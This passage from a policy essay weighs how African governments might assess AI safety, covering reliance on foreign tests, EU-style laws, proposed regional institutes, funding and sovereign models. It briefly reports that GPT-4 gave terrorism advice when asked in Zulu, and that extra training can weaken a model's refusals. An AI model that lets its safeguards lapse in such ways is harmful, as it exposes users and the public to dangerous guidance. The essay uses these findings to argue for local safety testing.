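Urgent needs can also be a reason not to buy AI. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), a record of a roundtable on AI safety in Africa, reports Chinasa Okolo's view that suppliers are pressing governments to buy AI they often don't need. Okolo thinks hospitals, teachers' pay and a reliable electricity grid would solve many problems better. The businessman Tony Elumelu, whom Iluobe and Selvan quote, said Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacks common access to electricity. His remark, if taken seriously, is an argument against the AI programme as well as the safety test.

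### Relying on tests done abroad

UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued at the opening of the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 that safety travels with the technology once countries agree on how to test AI, measure risk and assign responsibility. This is plausible for some dangers, since a model that can help design a virus in London can also do so in Lagos. The British institute has staff and access that no African body has, and repeating its work would waste the time of scarce specialists.

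Orembo objects that Guterres assumed countries already agree on what safety is. Foreign safeguards also depend on institutions that can impose consequences for a published weakness, such as courts, data protection authorities and a press able to expose failures. A developer's report that its model performs poorly in Swahili would protect patients in Kisumu only if somebody in Kenya read it and could act on it. At the roundtable, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that many governments think "AI is ChatGPT". Officials who know so little would struggle to judge which foreign results apply to them.

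Even the results of tests for severe harm may not fully apply to African languages. Wiaterek and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. GPT-4 is an old model and its successors probably refuse more often, but a British test in English would not establish whether they refuse in Zulu.

Wiaterek and colleagues also argue that countries outside the international forums will miss warnings because nobody will volunteer them. They overlook Kenya's membership when they describe Africa as excluded from the network of safety institutes, but the African Union's other 54 members are outside it. In *Priorities for Africa*, Tombe (2026) likewise argues that global governance alone is not enough and calls for stronger regional and national responses.

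Governments can rely on foreign regulators' assessments and still make their own decisions, as medicines regulators often do with drugs. African governments could use foreign tests of whether an AI model could help someone build weapons, and focus their own testing on local languages and conditions, which foreign testers seldom cover.

### Copying the EU's law

Drafters in Kenya and Ethiopia have good reasons to borrow European risk classes. The text already exists, and a company that has prepared documents for EU regulators could send the same ones to Kenyan regulators. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that the AI Act is spreading much as the EU's data protection law did, through what scholars call the "Brussels Effect".

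In a June 2026 allAfrica article, Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u say they expect copying European rules to fail. Many African countries passed data protection laws but then did not set up an office to enforce them, or gave the office too little money, and an AI law could easily go the same way. They also blame the copying itself, because European rules assume a mature digital market, a well-funded regulator and consumers who know their rights, and African governments adopted earlier European rules on data and cybercrime with little regard for local conditions.

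Yilma and Mutung'u still want AI laws, but they want lawmakers to first ask how companies and governments use AI, who controls the data, who bears the harm when a system fails, and whose interests nobody protects. A drafter who started with those questions would consider patients who speak Dholuo much sooner than one who started with European risk classes.

Weak enforcement would undermine original laws as well as copied ones, and the local bills proposed so far have not been better. A 2023 Nigerian bill lists ethical principles and provides for risk assessments but does not sort risks by level, and Okolo and Raji find that it lacks the legal and technical detail to work. A Kenyan bill from the same year would create a professional society for robotics and AI and require licences. Critics thought it narrow and hard to enforce.

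The African Union's strategy offers another starting point, which Okolo and Raji see as a possible basis for a binding regional agreement. It sorts risks into environmental harm, system faults such as bias, wider effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values. Because these categories don't indicate severity, a regulator would still need something like the European levels to decide which products to inspect first.

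A borrowed law can also work. Kenya's Data Protection Act closely follows the European model, and the High Court used it to make Worldcoin delete the biometric data it had collected. That case had determined petitioners and a simple remedy, which may matter more than where the law came from.

Kenya's drafters arguably copied the wrong part of the AI Act. They took the risk classes, which need many inspectors, and left out the right of firms like the one in Nairobi to get technical information from the developer. That right would cost the Kenyan state very little. A developer might ignore it because Kenya's market is much smaller than Europe's, but complying would take little extra work once the developer had written the documents for European customers.

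### Three proposals for a shared institute

Orembo doubts that 54 African countries could each build a sophisticated evaluation institute and proposes one regional institute working through the African Union. Community groups would have a central role, because they often see harm before it appears in any official report.

Segun and colleagues include an African AI Safety Institute in a five-point plan. The other points are:

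- policy that starts from the human rights of the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms
- public education about AI, from schools to ministries
- an early warning system for fake and manipulative content, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years

The forum would involve all 55 member states, report each year on incidents and gaps, draft model regulations and negotiate collectively with technology companies. The early warning system needs more caution than the plan gives it, because a government that doesn't tolerate opposition could use it to find its critics. The system would monitor messaging as well as social media and radio, and flag "incendiary narratives" in languages such as Oromo. Segun and colleagues themselves observe that many African leaders have a poor record of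 tolerating opposition.

Wiaterek and colleagues propose starting smaller. The Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa initiated, would first gather existing experts into a temporary working group and then set up a permanent task force to evaluate models and advise governments. They chose a regional body partly for speed, since plans for national AI governance often take one to two years or longer. As countries built their own units, the task force would become a forum for sharing results.

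These proposals are less independent than they look. Wiaterek and Abungu worked on both the task force proposal and the white paper by Segun and colleagues, and Abungu and Okolo both contributed to Ireri and colleagues' case for African evaluations. The agreement among these proposals comes from a fairly small group of specialists, though the group includes many of the people who know the subject best.

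#### What the institute would test

The institute proposed in the white paper would test locally developed models. For frontier models, it would "work to secure access" to the advanced computing it needs. These priorities do little for the Kisumu assistant, which uses an American model. Segun and colleagues are right that a shortage of computing power rules out large automated evaluations, but a screening test of the Kisumu assistant would need very little computing power.

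The choice of host for the task force also matters. Wiaterek and colleagues expect the Africa AI Council to concentrate on innovation and avoid heavy regulation, so a task force inside it might hesitate to publish a bad result for a company that had just promised to build a data centre. They want the experts to be independent enough to work with others, but they do not specify the host or the degree of autonomy.

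#### Who would pay

None of the three proposals has a budget. Suppose an institute tested five models in ten languages twice a year, and experts graded 500 answers per model in each language every time. At the Rwandan study's price per answer, the grading would cost about $460,000 a year, or about $8,400 for each of the Union's members. Salaries would probably cost more than the grading. One Swahili test could serve Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, although clinicians would have to check the answers against each country's treatment guidelines.

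Donors are the most likely source of money at first, as they were for the hub in Cape Town. Emily Middleton, a British official, hoped at its launch that it would become a "centre of gravity" for African-led research, according to AI4D. Donors can act quickly but can also withdraw, and an institute that depends on British grants may shift its focus towards the risks that concern the British government. According to iAfrica, the East African Community has adopted a regional AI fund. The fund might pay for tests in the members' shared languages if its rules allow.

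TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority* warns that a donor-funded body might issue good advice that nobody has to follow, and that an institute backed by the African Union might set standards too slowly to keep up with the models. The article favours a light regulatory hub with regional centres for computing and data.

#### Who would let it in

Any of these bodies would need a voluntary agreement with the developer to get access to a closed model before release. The British and American institutes have such agreements, but developers have less reason to sign one with a new African institute.

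South African President Cyril Ramaphosa proposed another route at the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026: an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). The proposal includes mandatory reporting of serious incidents and investment in developing countries' own AI. BRICS includes China as well as Egypt and Ethiopia, so the mechanism might get more cooperation from Chinese developers than an African institute could. But the Chinese government would have a stake in any findings about Qwen or DeepSeek, just as the US government has in its own tests of them.

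### What the medicines agency shows

African governments have already tried to pool expert judgement on medicines, another product that users cannot check for themselves. Semafor's *Africa gets first continent-wide medical regulator* (2025) reports that only nine of the African Union's 55 members had medicines regulation that met the World Health Organization's standards. The African Medicines Agency is meant to help countries recognise each other's approvals.

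The African Medicines Agency has taken a long time to set up. The European Medicines Agency's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)* dates the preceding harmonisation programme to 2009. The treaty that created the agency followed in 2019. The agency began work in October 2025 and inaugurated its technical committees on 26 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). If an AI institute took seven years after its treaty to convene its experts, its initial plan would cover models that were no longer in use.

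By that October, 34 of the 55 states had ratified the treaty (allAfrica, *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty*, 2026). Most governments therefore seem willing to join a shared scientific body, but 21 had not ratified after seven years. Ratifying the treaty is also easier than accepting an unwelcome finding. *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel* (Adepoju, 2026) counts trust among the problems the agency inherited, along with slow and fragmented regulation. The agency's expert committees are meant to help by pooling scientific expertise and strengthening national authorities (allAfrica, *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation*, 2026).

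Unlike AI developers, drug makers have a reason to welcome a shared regulator, because national regulators can keep their products off the market. allAfrica's *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* recounts that a vaccine manufacturer asked whether the agency could spare it a separate process in every country. An AI developer can already offer a chatbot in most African countries without applying to anyone, so a shared approval would not save it any work.

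A regional AI institute would therefore need to tie its findings to a national power, and the most readily available is public purchasing. The health ministries of Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could agree not to buy a triage tool that fails a common Swahili test. That would need no treaty, and a ministry may find it easier to accept a result it had agreed in advance to follow. The result would have to expire when the developer changed the model. Medicines regulators seldom face this problem because a drug's formula does not change as quickly.

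Smaller groups of countries can also act sooner than all 55 African Union members. *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that six Francophone West African countries adopted a shared framework in July 2026. An advocacy organisation, Niyel, led the work, so it is uncertain how far ministries will follow the framework.

### Would an African model be safer?

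People who call for AI sovereignty want different things. Segun and colleagues want Africa to control its own infrastructure and digital ecosystem. Wiaterek and colleagues want enough expertise to limit AI's harms and negotiate as equals. A country could have that expertise and still import every model. John Kamara, whose company AICE Africa is a partner in Eswatini's new centre, has said that sovereignty needs institutions that can "evaluate, govern and improve the systems they depend on", according to a report by Nairobi's Capital FM, republished by allAfrica. In B&FT's *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?* (2026), Paulette Watson wants businesses as well as governments to build this ability.

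Owning the technology is much harder. The Institute for Security Studies warns that a bid for AI sovereignty will be hard to sustain without the infrastructure for homegrown AI. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and Segun and colleagues think the continent would lag behind even if every African country put all its computing into larger models. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027. For now, a sovereign model would usually be a foreign open-weight model with extra African training.

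Segun and colleagues expect local training to make models more accurate and less biased, and HelpMum's adapted Llama in Nigeria supports this. But several of the medical models that Yang and colleagues tested did worse than the general models they were built from, and Lugha-Llama scored far below GPT-4.1 in African languages. Lugha-Llama is much smaller than GPT-4.1, but it is the size of model that most African teams can afford to train. A clinic that switched to a local model because it was local could therefore easily get worse advice. Extra training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new training material is harmless.

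The firmer advantage is accountability. If a company in Nairobi trained the model, Kenyan inspectors could demand its records, a Kenyan court would have jurisdiction over its directors, and its engineers could correct the mistake with *homa* the same week. But having the model's weights would not reveal why it made the mistake. Jonathan Shock, who directs the University of Cape Town's AI initiative, said at the roundtable that it is "really difficult to tell what's actually happening" inside a model's weights. Testers would still have to question the model and grade its answers.

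A regional institute would be better placed than a national one to grade a state-funded model, particularly if its money came from several countries. The government that paid for the model would want it to succeed, and a national institute might come under pressure to pass it. State control also carries a political risk, because a government that ran its own chatbot could suppress answers it disliked without needing a company's cooperation. Segun and colleagues recall that Nigeria's government sought back-end access to Twitter in 2022 so that it could delete posts it considered inappropriate or hostile.

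Local computing does not guarantee local control either. Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, but a ministry that rents space in one would still depend on a foreign company. The more modest African Compute Initiative, which Shock announced at the roundtable, will share advanced processors and cloud services among researchers at African universities. They could use these to run the largest open-weight models, which few African testers can do on their own equipment.

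### What African governments can bargain with

A single government has some power over a developer because it can refuse to buy, block a service or choose a competitor. Thigo suggested that governments use companies' desire for African customers to get safety benchmarks and audits written into public contracts. The panel also advised governments not to depend on one supplier and to stay able to work without AI. A clinic that can go back to paper triage can reject a bad update, and buyers who can switch suppliers benefit from the rivalry between American and Chinese companies.

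How much a government can get from an AI developer depends on what it asks for. Suppose a developer earns $2 million a year in a mid-sized African country, and the government demands a testing programme that costs $460,000. The developer might well refuse to spend 23% of its revenue there on testing. If 20 such countries asked for the same programme, the cost would be about 1% of their combined $40 million in revenue. If each country wanted its own version, the cost would again be 23%. Agreeing on a single test would therefore give the governments much of their bargaining power, more than the threat to leave would.

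A single ministry, without the backing of a bloc, might persuade a developer to give notice before a model changes, provide a contact for reporting errors and share its existing safety documents, because these require little work. Early access to unreleased models is harder to get. A leak could cost the developer far more than it earns from African sales, so even 20 countries negotiating together might not get access.

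A bloc would also need all its members to keep requiring the test. A country that wants to become the region's AI hub could waive it in return for a data centre or free access, and the developer would then have less reason to satisfy the other members. At the roundtable, Thigo pleaded with African governments to "stop competing".

### Which positions can go together

A county government could adopt a triage assistant this year, rely on British and American tests for weapons risks, and require a regional Swahili test before it pays. Kenya's parliament could borrow the EU's right to technical documents without copying the whole AI Act. The same clinics could use an African model if it passed the same test as the American one.

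Adopting AI systems without conditions would not fit with a common test, because every waiver weakens the test. A strict rule that health data must stay in the country would conflict with relying on the best closed models, unless their developers agreed to host them locally. If Kenya set up a full European-style regulator while the African Union set up an institute, the two would have to recruit from the same few specialists.
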